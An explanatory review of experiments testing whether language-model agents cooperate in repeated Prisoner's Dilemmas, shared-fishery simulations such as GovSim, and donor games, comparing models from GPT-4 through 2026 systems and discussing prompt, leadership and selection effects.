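# Do Language-Model Agents Cooperate or Collapse? The Experimental Evidence

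## Do two language models cooperate when they play the same game repeatedly?

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a situation in text, chooses an action, and sees the result before choosing again. Companies have begun to use such agents to buy things and negotiate for people, so the agents increasingly deal with one another. The results depend on how the agents' choices combine, which tests of a single model do not measure. Researchers therefore put the agents into games from economics, most often social dilemmas, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all act selfishly. An agent cooperates when it gives up some gain of its own to help the group, and defects when it acts selfishly. The experiments range from two agents playing ten rounds against each other to groups that share a natural resource and populations in which agents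 learn from successful predecessors.

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. One version awards these points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 8 for you, 8 for the other | 0 for you, 10 for the other |
| **You defect** | 10 for you, 0 for the other | 5 for you, 5 for the other |

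A player always earns more by defecting, getting 10 instead of 8 if the other player cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. But when both players defect, each earns 5 instead of the 8 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change players' incentives, because players who see earlier moves can reward and punish them. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other defects once, and then always defects. Suppose your partner plays grim trigger and each round is followed by another with probability p. Always cooperating earns 8/(1 − p) points on average. Always defecting earns 10 in the first round and 5 in each later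 round, for an average total of 10 + 5p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is 0.4 or more, so even a selfish player has reason to cooperate if another round is likely enough.

Players lose that reason to cooperate when they know which round is last. In the last round of a ten-round game, their choices cannot affect later rounds, so both should defect. Since both can foresee this, cooperating in round nine gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, which economists call backward induction, is why the standard prediction for a game of known length is defection from the start. A game with an unknown end can support cooperation.

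### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Much of the later work builds on *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). In this study, five language models played 144 two-player games, with two options per player, for ten rounds each. The models, all from 2022 and 2023, were GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic) and Llama 2 70B (Meta). An earlier version with the same title (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) covered only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

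In every round, the prompt gave the rules, the history so far, and a choice between two neutral letters, F and J. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer. They accepted only a single token, roughly a word or part of one, so the models could not reason in writing before they chose.

GPT-4 performed best overall in the study, and all the models did fairly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, where GPT-4 scored 0.871 out of 1. A high score does not imply cooperation, however, and GPT-4 earned its score mostly by defecting. The score is a player's own points divided by the most it could have earned if both sides had acted to its advantage in every round, which is 100 points over ten rounds with the payoffs in the table. Two players who cooperate throughout score 0.80 each, while a player who defects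 throughout against a partner who always cooperates scores 1.00.

To see whether a model would rebuild trust, Akata and colleagues scripted a player that defects in round one and cooperates in the next nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round one and never again. It scored 0 in the first round and 10 in each of the others, for a total of 90, while its partner finished with 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated from round two onward, it would have scored 72 and its partner 82. Retaliating therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54. When told in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which works out to 95 points under the same payoffs.

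GPT-4 made this gain only because the scripted partner never retaliates. If the partner had instead opened with a defection and then copied GPT-4's previous move, permanent retaliation would have earned GPT-4 10 points in round two and 5 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 50. Forgiving would still have earned 72. The test clearly shows unforgiving play, but under its setup such play scored higher than forgiving.

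GPT-4's play also does not fit backward induction, which rules out the cooperation it showed in round one. In further trials, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behavior in the last round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue. Its defections matched the equilibrium, but there was no sign that the length of the game had caused them.

GPT-4's unforgiving play persisted through most changes of wording. The researchers varied the order and names of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins. Joint cooperation with the scripted player stayed at or under 10 percent in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. Cover stories, explicit goals and longer games did not remove the pattern either. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again, and the 2023 version did so from round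 three. People also forgive more readily when they know that others sometimes defect by accident.

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game, where its choices lowered its own score as well as its partner's. In the Battle of the Sexes, one player prefers football and the other ballet, but both would rather be together than apart. If they choose the same activity, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted player that alternates between the two options, and GPT-4 picked its own favorite every time. The two matched in only half the rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points, while taking turns would have given it 85.

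When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from round five onward, and from round three when it observed the same game without playing. But it did not use these predictions to choose its own moves. Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-4 started taking turns in round five.

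They tried the same method on 195 people, who each played ten rounds of both games against GPT-4 without knowing whether the opponent was a person or a program. Some faced the plain model and others the version that predicted their move first. In the Battle of the Sexes, predicting first clearly raised the rate of matching and the participants' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and scores did not measurably change. Better predictions can help a model coordinate, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma they are equally useful for exploiting the partner, so the weaker effect there is not surprising.

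### Were other early models more forgiving?

*Nicer Than Humans*, which Fontana, Pierri and Aiello posted in 2024 and published in 2025, seems to contradict the GPT-4 result. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. The prompt told the models to aim for the most points in the long run and showed them the last ten rounds. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30 percent of the time. Against opponents that defected more often, their play looked like grim trigger.

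The comparison with people calls for some caution because it relies on published experiments in which humans played other humans, not the random opponents the models faced. When Fontana and colleagues gave Llama 2 the whole history of a game against an opponent that always defected, it first learned to defect, then gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. With only ten rounds of history it kept defecting, so some of its apparent forgiveness was a failure to use a long record.

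GPT-4 never forgave a single defection, even from a partner that defected only once in ten rounds. That 10 percent defection rate is well inside the range where Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were lenient, so the opponent's hostility cannot explain the difference. Differences between models explain more. Under the same protocol as Llama 2, Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with every opponent that defected at all, and Fontana and colleagues connect its caution to the earlier findings of Akata's group. The two studies' protocols also differ in the length of the game, the timing of the defections, and the temperature, which Fontana and colleagues set at 0.7. Because they did not run GPT-4, we don't know how much of the gap these choices account for.

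### What newer models do

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, January 2026) allows an unusually direct comparison with GPT-4. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. The answers give a strategy for each model, which can be used to calculate how it would perform against any opponent's strategy.

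Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so 41 times in 50. All five cooperated after mutual cooperation. When they had cooperated and their partner had defected, four always defected in the next round, while Llama cooperated 13 times in 50. The models differed more when they had just defected against a partner who cooperated, which is the situation GPT-4 faced from round three of the scripted test. Claude returned to cooperation every time, Llama 49 times in 50, GPT-5 27 times, Gemini once and GPT-4o never. If Claude reacted only to the last round, it would answer the scripted player's single defection with one of its own and then cooperate again. Under the payoffs Akata's group used, each player would finish with 74 points, whereas GPT-4 got 90 and its partner 10. On the same assumption, GPT-4o would keep defecting, as GPT-4 did.

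Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another for ten rounds. When the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as exactly ten, four models still cooperated to the end, and only GPT-5 defected, in the last round of every game and never earlier. So none of the models applied backward induction. The four cooperative models also passed up a higher payoff in the final round, when defecting pays more whatever the partner does. It is hard to tell from the choices alone whether they cooperated on principle or overlooked the gain. Claude also kept the same strategy when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 1 to 50 percent, which suggests that it was not taking the game's expected length into account.

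Repetition seems to carry much of this cooperation, given that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas in the benchmark *CoopEval*.

Cooperation varied much more between models in the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games in April 2026. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models differed little in games of coordination or competition.

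Those two figures pool ten games, including three public goods games and one about whether to go to a crowded bar, so they are not rates for the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. The two figures also involve different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials per combination, whereas the nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, once each. Since some of those scripts always defect, even a model that played tit-for-tat perfectly would fall well short of 100 percent.

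This problem has less effect on Affonso's figures for how models respond to their opponent's previous move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 83.6 and 0.3 percent, closer to grim trigger. GPT-5 Nano's were 2.1 and 1.0 percent, so it almost always defected, whatever its opponent had done. Models from different developers do behave differently, though the size of the gap depends on the mix of games and opponents.

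Affonso also reports that cooperation fell over time in OpenAI's models and rose in Google's, but the full set of models does not support a steady trend at either company. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4, though, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, about as much as GPT-4o Mini, and Google's rate dropped from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An upgrade can raise or lower cooperation substantially.

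The models also differ in whether they stop cooperating in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6 percent of the time in round nine and 56.9 percent in round ten, whereas people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso suggests that Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that they may just not apply backward induction. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the chance of the game ending did not affect Claude Sonnet 4's behavior, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

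Llama 3.3 70B appears in both 2026 studies, with results that are difficult to reconcile. It cooperated in every round of every ten-round game that Pal and colleagues ran. In Affonso's data it cooperated 19.9 percent of the time, and less often after the opponent had cooperated (14.3 percent) than after a defection (22.2 percent), a pattern that fits no known strategy. The pooling of ten games and the labels for the options may each account for part of this. In the prompt that Pal and colleagues used to elicit strategies, the cooperative option was always L and always came first. Affonso shuffled the options, and according to the supplementary notes the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, which would make the history hard for a weaker model to follow. If so, the pattern reflects that difficulty more than the model's disposition.

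Very high cooperation rates raise similar doubts. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with human data and found that several cooperated more than 80 percent of the time in games with changing partners, where people averaged 28.5 percent. Akata and colleagues had excluded several small open models from their main experiments because these chose whichever option came first more than 95 percent of the time. A small model's cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless someone has checked for a bias toward the first option.

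In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write complete strategies instead of choosing a move each round, then turned the strategies into code and let the more successful ones spread through a small population. When the population started out balanced and no moves went wrong by accident, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most cooperative models, unlike the small OpenAI models in Affonso's comparison. However, the prompts told the models whether to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies. The results therefore measure how well a model's cooperative strategies fare against its aggressive ones, and a model could do well on that measure even if it would defect when given the choice.

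Instructions may matter more than any of these differences between models. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their neutral prompt, which already told the models that their reward was the total of their points. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always, although Claude had always cooperated after mutual defection under the neutral prompt. Llama moved to grim trigger, and GPT-5 remained somewhat willing to cooperate. A request to think about fair outcomes made all five models cooperate after mutual defection.

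## Can a group of agents share a resource without using it up?

In a two-player game, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return. But in a group that shares a fishery or a pasture, a member who retaliates by taking more also harms those who held back. Economists call fisheries and pastures common-pool resources, meaning that many people can draw on them and that they regrow unless people take too much. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource tend to ruin it, which he called the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later described communities that had avoided this by making their own rules.

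*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language-model agents can share a resource in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time. It then reveals who caught what, and the agents discuss the results in a group chat, where they can propose limits or make promises that nothing enforces. After the chat, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months, and the survival rate is the share of runs that get that far. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, with shepherds on a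 shared pasture and factory owners polluting a shared river.

The sustainability threshold is the most the group can catch in one month without leaving a smaller stock for the next. It is half the current stock, because the remaining fish double. When the lake is full at 100 tons, the five agents can take 10 tons each, and the remaining 50 double back to 100. They can repeat this indefinitely. If each agent takes 12 tons, the group takes 60, and the remaining 40 double to 80. Taking another 60 the next month leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month, the lake no longer holds enough for each agent to take 12 tons.

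An agent that takes 10 tons a month for 12 months catches 120 tons in total. When a group empties the lake in the first month, the average is 20 tons per agent. The instructions tell each agent to optimize its income over many months and give no end date, so even a selfish agent has reason to leave enough fish for the lake to refill. But an agent can still gain by taking more than the others. If one agent takes 15 tons while the others take 10, the next month's stock is 10 tons smaller. If the group then shares the cut needed to refill the lake, that agent loses only 2 tons after gaining 5.

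Piatti and colleagues list 13 models in their main results, with five runs per scenario and therefore 15 per model. Eight of the 13 never reached month 12, and most of those emptied the resource in the first month or two. The other five had at least one surviving run:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
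| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

The top two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, differ by only one run, so their order means little. The scenario made a bigger difference. GPT-4-turbo survived every fishery run but no pasture run, although the arithmetic was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because agents only need to track fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass. This explanation fits the GPT models but not Opus, which did better in the pasture than in the fishery.

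### Selfishness or failure to calculate?

Emptying the lake in the first month is a poor strategy even for a selfish agent. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not foresee the long-term effects of their harvests. To check, they gave each model four sets of 150 problems, each set testing a different skill, such as predicting next month's stock or working out the threshold. Scores on all four tests correlated closely with survival time. The best predictor was a test in which a model chose a harvest without a group. Scores on it accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Even so, no model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30 percent of the time.

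These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. More capable models tend to do better at most things, so almost any test of reasoning might predict survival. The harvest test is also nearly the same task as the game. A model could fail the test because it can't work out the sustainable amount, or because it works out the amount and takes more anyway.

Agents could also empty the lake because they mistrust each other, even if they can all do the arithmetic. Suppose an agent expects the other four to take 20 tons each. If it takes the last 20, it gets 20 tons. If it takes only 10, the remaining 10 double to 20, but the others will probably take most of those too. An agent gains from holding back only if enough of the others do the same.

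Discussion should help with mistrust, and it seemed to help. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10 percent of their runs, overuse rose by 22 percent. Of the agents' messages, 54 percent were negotiation, 45 percent shared information or proposed solutions, and only 1 percent were excuses or punishment. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the threshold. However, the first discussion comes after the first harvest, which is too late for a group that empties the lake in the first month.

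The researchers also tested how well an established group copes with a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined. Its prompt told it to make money, to break rules if necessary, and not to care whether any fish were left in the future. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, or from eight runs to five. In one of the surviving runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it. Because the newcomer was instructed to be selfish, the test does not show whether models become selfish without such instructions. A difference of three runs is also too small to measure the damage precisely.

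### "What if everybody did that?"

Piatti and colleagues tested a prompt based on universalization, a long-standing idea in moral philosophy that people should judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Each agent received a note giving the current sustainable amount and stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than that. Average survival time rose by about four months, excluding cases that had already reached the maximum. GPT-4o survived all 15 of its runs with the note, compared with eight of 15 without it.

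But the prompt gives the agents the sustainable harvest limit as well as the moral principle. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of prompt and attribute most of the improvement to the number. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that moral reasoning increases cooperation, but it suggests that the agents were not overfishing simply out of selfishness. Telling an agent the limit doesn't change what it gains by exceeding it, so an agent that simply wanted more fish would have no reason to stop. The number could have helped by replacing a calculation the models got wrong, or by giving all five agents the same limit before the first harvest, when they couldn't yet talk.

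The number was not enough for some models. Without the prompt, Llama 3 70B never survived past the first month. With it, the model survived every run in the fishery and pollution scenarios but still exhausted the pasture in the first month every time. A selfish model would probably have overused all three resources, so this looks more like trouble applying the number than like greed.

### Replications and mixed groups

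*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per setup. The models from the original study passed or failed as they had before. Among the newer models added, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run with close to the maximum catch, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

When GPT-4o-mini failed, each agent ended up with exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. The agents may have worked out a fair share of the stock instead of a sustainable one. With the universalization prompt, agents running on the same model each reached the maximum of 120 tons.

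Curvo and colleagues then mixed the two models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all 12 months in every run. Groups with three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in only one run in three, and with fewer DeepSeek agents the fish stock collapsed almost immediately. The GPT-4o-mini agents did respond to discussion. In one published exchange, an agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to a limit of 10 after a DeepSeek agent pointed out the danger.

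Agreeing on 10 tons each may not be enough by then. Suppose four agents take 10 tons in the first month and the fifth takes 20. The lake starts the second month with 80 tons, which allows only 8 tons per agent. If everyone now takes 10, the stock runs out in the fourth month. The group therefore has to cut below its normal limit to recover, and the DeepSeek agents did so when necessary. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted an average of only 3.7 months, although groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo survived every run. A model's record with copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will do in a group with other models.

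Curvo and colleagues also tried a scenario in which housemates must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet nearly all the models passed, including GPT-4o-mini and several small Llama models. The researchers compare this result to loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation is that a careless guess does less harm here. An agent that takes too many fish endangers the lake, while one that removes too much trash mostly wastes its own effort. So passing the trash scenario doesn't necessarily mean that a model calculated better or cared more about the group.

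Later studies contradicted the original finding that only the largest models succeed. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with a fifth as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, could sustain the resource. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect of size among the older models, but found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Newer models also needed explicit limits less, which again suggests that difficulty with calculation was a large part of the early problem.

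### What newer models do

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested 11 models in a similar game with four agents and no discussion. When all agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results survived every run, and the sixth, o4-mini, survived two of five runs. The five included GPT-4o-mini, which had failed in GovSim.

Agents give up less by holding back in this game, though. They earn points for what they take and also receive an equal share of what remains. Taking another $3 from the pool earns an agent 1 point but reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75, for a net gain of only 0.25 before counting the lost regrowth. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of each extra ton. The high survival rates therefore don't show that newer models can preserve a resource without discussion when they have more to gain by taking extra.

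Borah then made one agent a "king", which sees what the other three have taken and can take any amount of what is left. GPT-4o still survived every run, o3 survived two of five, and the other four models survived none. When the king could also misreport the size of the pool, survival across all 11 models fell by 87.3 percent compared with the equal game.

A failure to calculate is a less convincing explanation here. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 questions of a separate test, but its groups with a king collapsed almost at once. The king did not benefit either. The four agents earned a combined average of 42 points, compared with 1,032 when they had equal power. Even if the king had received all 42, it would have earned far less than the average of 258 for each member of an equal group.

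A more recent study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026), uses a setup closer to GovSim's. Eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, fished in groups of five. When the groups had no way to make binding rules, they got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs. Many of the 2024 groups were ruined by a single agent taking more than the whole group's sustainable catch, but this happened in only about 1 percent of harvests in the newer study. The groups still took too much between them in about a fifth of rounds.

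That 52.5 percent is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's 53.3 percent in GovSim, because each agent in Rehm's game needs 7 tons a round, and one that falls short without savings leaves the game permanently. In the unaided game, Mistral Large 3's lake lasted all 12 rounds in every run and the group never took too much, yet on average fewer than two of its five agents were left. The others starved because they caught too little, although the lake could have fed them all. All five of these runs would count as successes under GovSim's survival rate, but none do under Rehm's.

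### Do leaders and binding rules help?

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a modified GovSim with eight agents, six rounds and random regrowth. Each candidate proposed a harvesting plan, the other agents voted, and the winner's plan guided the group, although each agent still chose its own catch. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 percent longer.

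It is not clear how much of this came from voting, because the candidates had personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents and no formal plan. When GPT-4o agents were told to be truthful, groups with elected leaders survived in 63 percent of runs and leaderless groups in none. But groups with a permanent leader who cared about the group's welfare survived in 90 percent, and those with a permanent competitive leader never survived. A good leader seems to matter more than an election, whose main benefit may be to keep bad leaders out. The agents usually voted for candidates who put the group first.

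Rehm let agents write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved them. These laws could limit catches, fine or pay agents, and even remove a member. With a healthy lake, survival without starvation rose from 21 of 40 runs (52.5 percent) to 30 (75 percent). The difference is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035 before and 0.211 after). The effect also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four of five, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with them.

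When the lake shrank, the laws made almost no difference. In a version where the sustainable catch eventually fell just short of what five agents needed, 5 percent of runs succeeded with or without laws. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually provide 28 tons a round, enough for four agents at 7 tons each but not for five. The group could survive by building up savings early or by removing a member. No runs succeeded without laws, and one in 40 did with them.

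The agents often proposed removing someone, but across all three versions, only 1.6 percent of these proposals passed when the ballot showed who would be removed. To find out why, Rehm took one such proposal and varied what voters saw. It passed 8.3 percent of the time when it removed a named agent immediately, and 54.7 percent when the removal would happen only in a later round. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

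Instructions had an even larger effect, as they did in the two-player games. In a separate test under severe scarcity, agents approved their own removal 91 percent of the time after a note about duty to the community, but 2.5 percent of the time after a note about self-interest.

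## Does cooperation grow or decline when agents copy successful predecessors?

In most experiments so far, nothing the agents learned in one run carried over to the next. Deployed agents may differ, because users and developers tend to replace agents that do badly and reuse the prompts of those that do well. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests how this kind of selection affects cooperation.

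The experiment used a version of the donor game. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. Every round, the program pairs them at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there will be. Before the first round, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, and the prompt repeats it whenever that agent is the donor.

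The six richest agents then survive with their strategies, and six new agents replace the rest. The new agents see the survivors' strategies and final scores and are prompted to modify this advice into their own strategies. Each full game is one generation, and a run lasts ten generations. Receiving in the last round is an advantage, so each generation plays twice to let every agent do so once. Survival depends on the average of the two scores.

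If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, half the agents end with 61,440 units and half with none, for an average of 30,720. The first round turns each pair's 20 units into 30, and each of the other 11 rounds doubles the total. Final wealth therefore rises much faster than generosity. If all donors gave the same share of their units in every round, the averages would be:

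| Share given each round | Average final units |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

### How reputation can make giving pay

A donor can't count on the recipient to return the favor. Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings to avoid repeat meetings. Twelve rounds with only 11 possible partners must include at least one repeat, but the prompt includes no record of the donor's own past dealings. Giving can therefore benefit the donor only through indirect reciprocity, which means helping someone because it earns a reputation that leads others to help you.

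The simplest such rule is to give only to agents who have given to others. In theory, this keeps out free riders, who take gifts but never give, as long as the benefit of a gift times the chance that the donor knows the recipient's reputation exceeds what the donor gives up. Since gifts double in value here, donors need to know the recipient's reputation more than half the time.

However, if agent A follows the rule and gives nothing to B because B is a free rider, a donor who sees only that A gave nothing will take A for a free rider too. Agents who give to everyone avoid this problem and leave the punishing to others, so they do at least as well as agents who punish. But if they take over the group, nobody is left to refuse the free riders.

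A lasting norm has to treat refusing to give to a free rider as justified, so donors need to know whether the recipient refused a free rider. Vallinder and Hughes therefore show each donor what the recipient, A, last gave to B, what B gave to C the round before, and what C gave to D before that. If A gave B nothing and B had given C nothing, A may have been punishing B.

### Ten generations of three models

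Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. On average, final wealth rose over the generations for Claude and changed little for Gemini. It fell in all five GPT-4o runs, but only by a few units because those agents had given so little to begin with. In the charts of a shorter version with the same title (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), no run exceeds 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini or 40 for GPT-4o. If everyone gave equally, those limits would correspond to giving about 80, 55 and 20 percent per round.

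The strategies changed in the same direction. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40 percent, and a tenth-generation agent started at 62 percent. For GPT-4o, the corresponding examples are 20 and 6 percent.

Cooperation among Claude agents took hold in three runs, where first-generation gifts had averaged 50, 53 and 54 percent, and failed in two, where they had averaged 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group is bound to end in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

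Five runs are too few to establish this. If initial generosity had no effect, the two runs that failed would still be the two with the least generous starts one time in ten. The researchers also formed the hypothesis after seeing these runs, so the same runs can't test it. A supplement shows ten more Claude runs but not their first-generation gifts. A better test would be to set the initial gifts deliberately and see which levels lead to cooperation.

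### Selection or rewriting?

It is also unclear whether selection caused the trends. An agent that gives less keeps more, so generous agents survive only if others reward them for it. Selection favored increasingly generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak.

The newcomers may also have changed the advice in a consistent direction. They were often more generous than the survivors they learned from in Claude's best run, and often less generous in GPT-4o's. Such a bias could make gifts rise or fall over ten generations even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

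A later experiment shows that the bias could be large. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a control group, where the program chose at random which agents to remove and copy, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent.

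Rewriting alone may therefore explain about half of the improvement, although the rise in the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Selection also had a clear effect. In a market that charged agents for the length of their answers, accuracy fell to 10 percent because shorter answers were more often wrong. The donor game has no control with random survival, so nobody can yet tell how much of its trends comes from selection and how much from rewriting.

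### Punishment and shorter histories

In a second version of the donor game, donors could also spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Experiments with people have found that this option, known as costly punishment, can support cooperation. When donors had this option, average wealth rose for Claude, fell sharply for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o.

Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, and each punishment destroyed some of both agents' wealth. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent. With six encounters a round, that comes to two to four punishments across all five runs, depending on whether the count includes both games in each generation. If the option to punish helped Claude agents, it must have worked almost entirely as a threat. But their results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain some of the gain.

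Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the chain of dealings from three links to one, so that donors saw only the recipient's own last gift. Cooperation then grew less for Claude, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. One would expect this if agents were using the longer chain to tell punishment from free riding. But the researchers point out that donors also learn more from the longer chain about how generous the group is in general. Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference.

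The researchers acknowledge several limits. The experiment replaced all the agents in a group at the same time, which real users would not do, and each group ran on a single model, while real populations mix different ones. The researchers also tested only one game and did not try many prompts. The results show that cooperation does not develop in every model under these conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o compare in general.

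### Have newer models played the donor game?

No one appears to have published a replication of the full ten-generation experiment. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested eight models in a similar game with fixed gifts and no generations. No two agents met more than once, and donors saw no public record of earlier gifts. In one version, recipients could tell the whole group what they thought of a donor, from praise to harsh criticism.

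Without this gossip, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never gave, even when the game had no fixed end. With gossip, they gave 69 to 100 percent of the time in such games. The other four models gave 0 to 36 percent of the time without gossip and 60 to 99 percent with it. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, which is consistent with backward induction. By contrast, most of the models in Pal and colleagues' two-player games cooperated to the end when the end was known.

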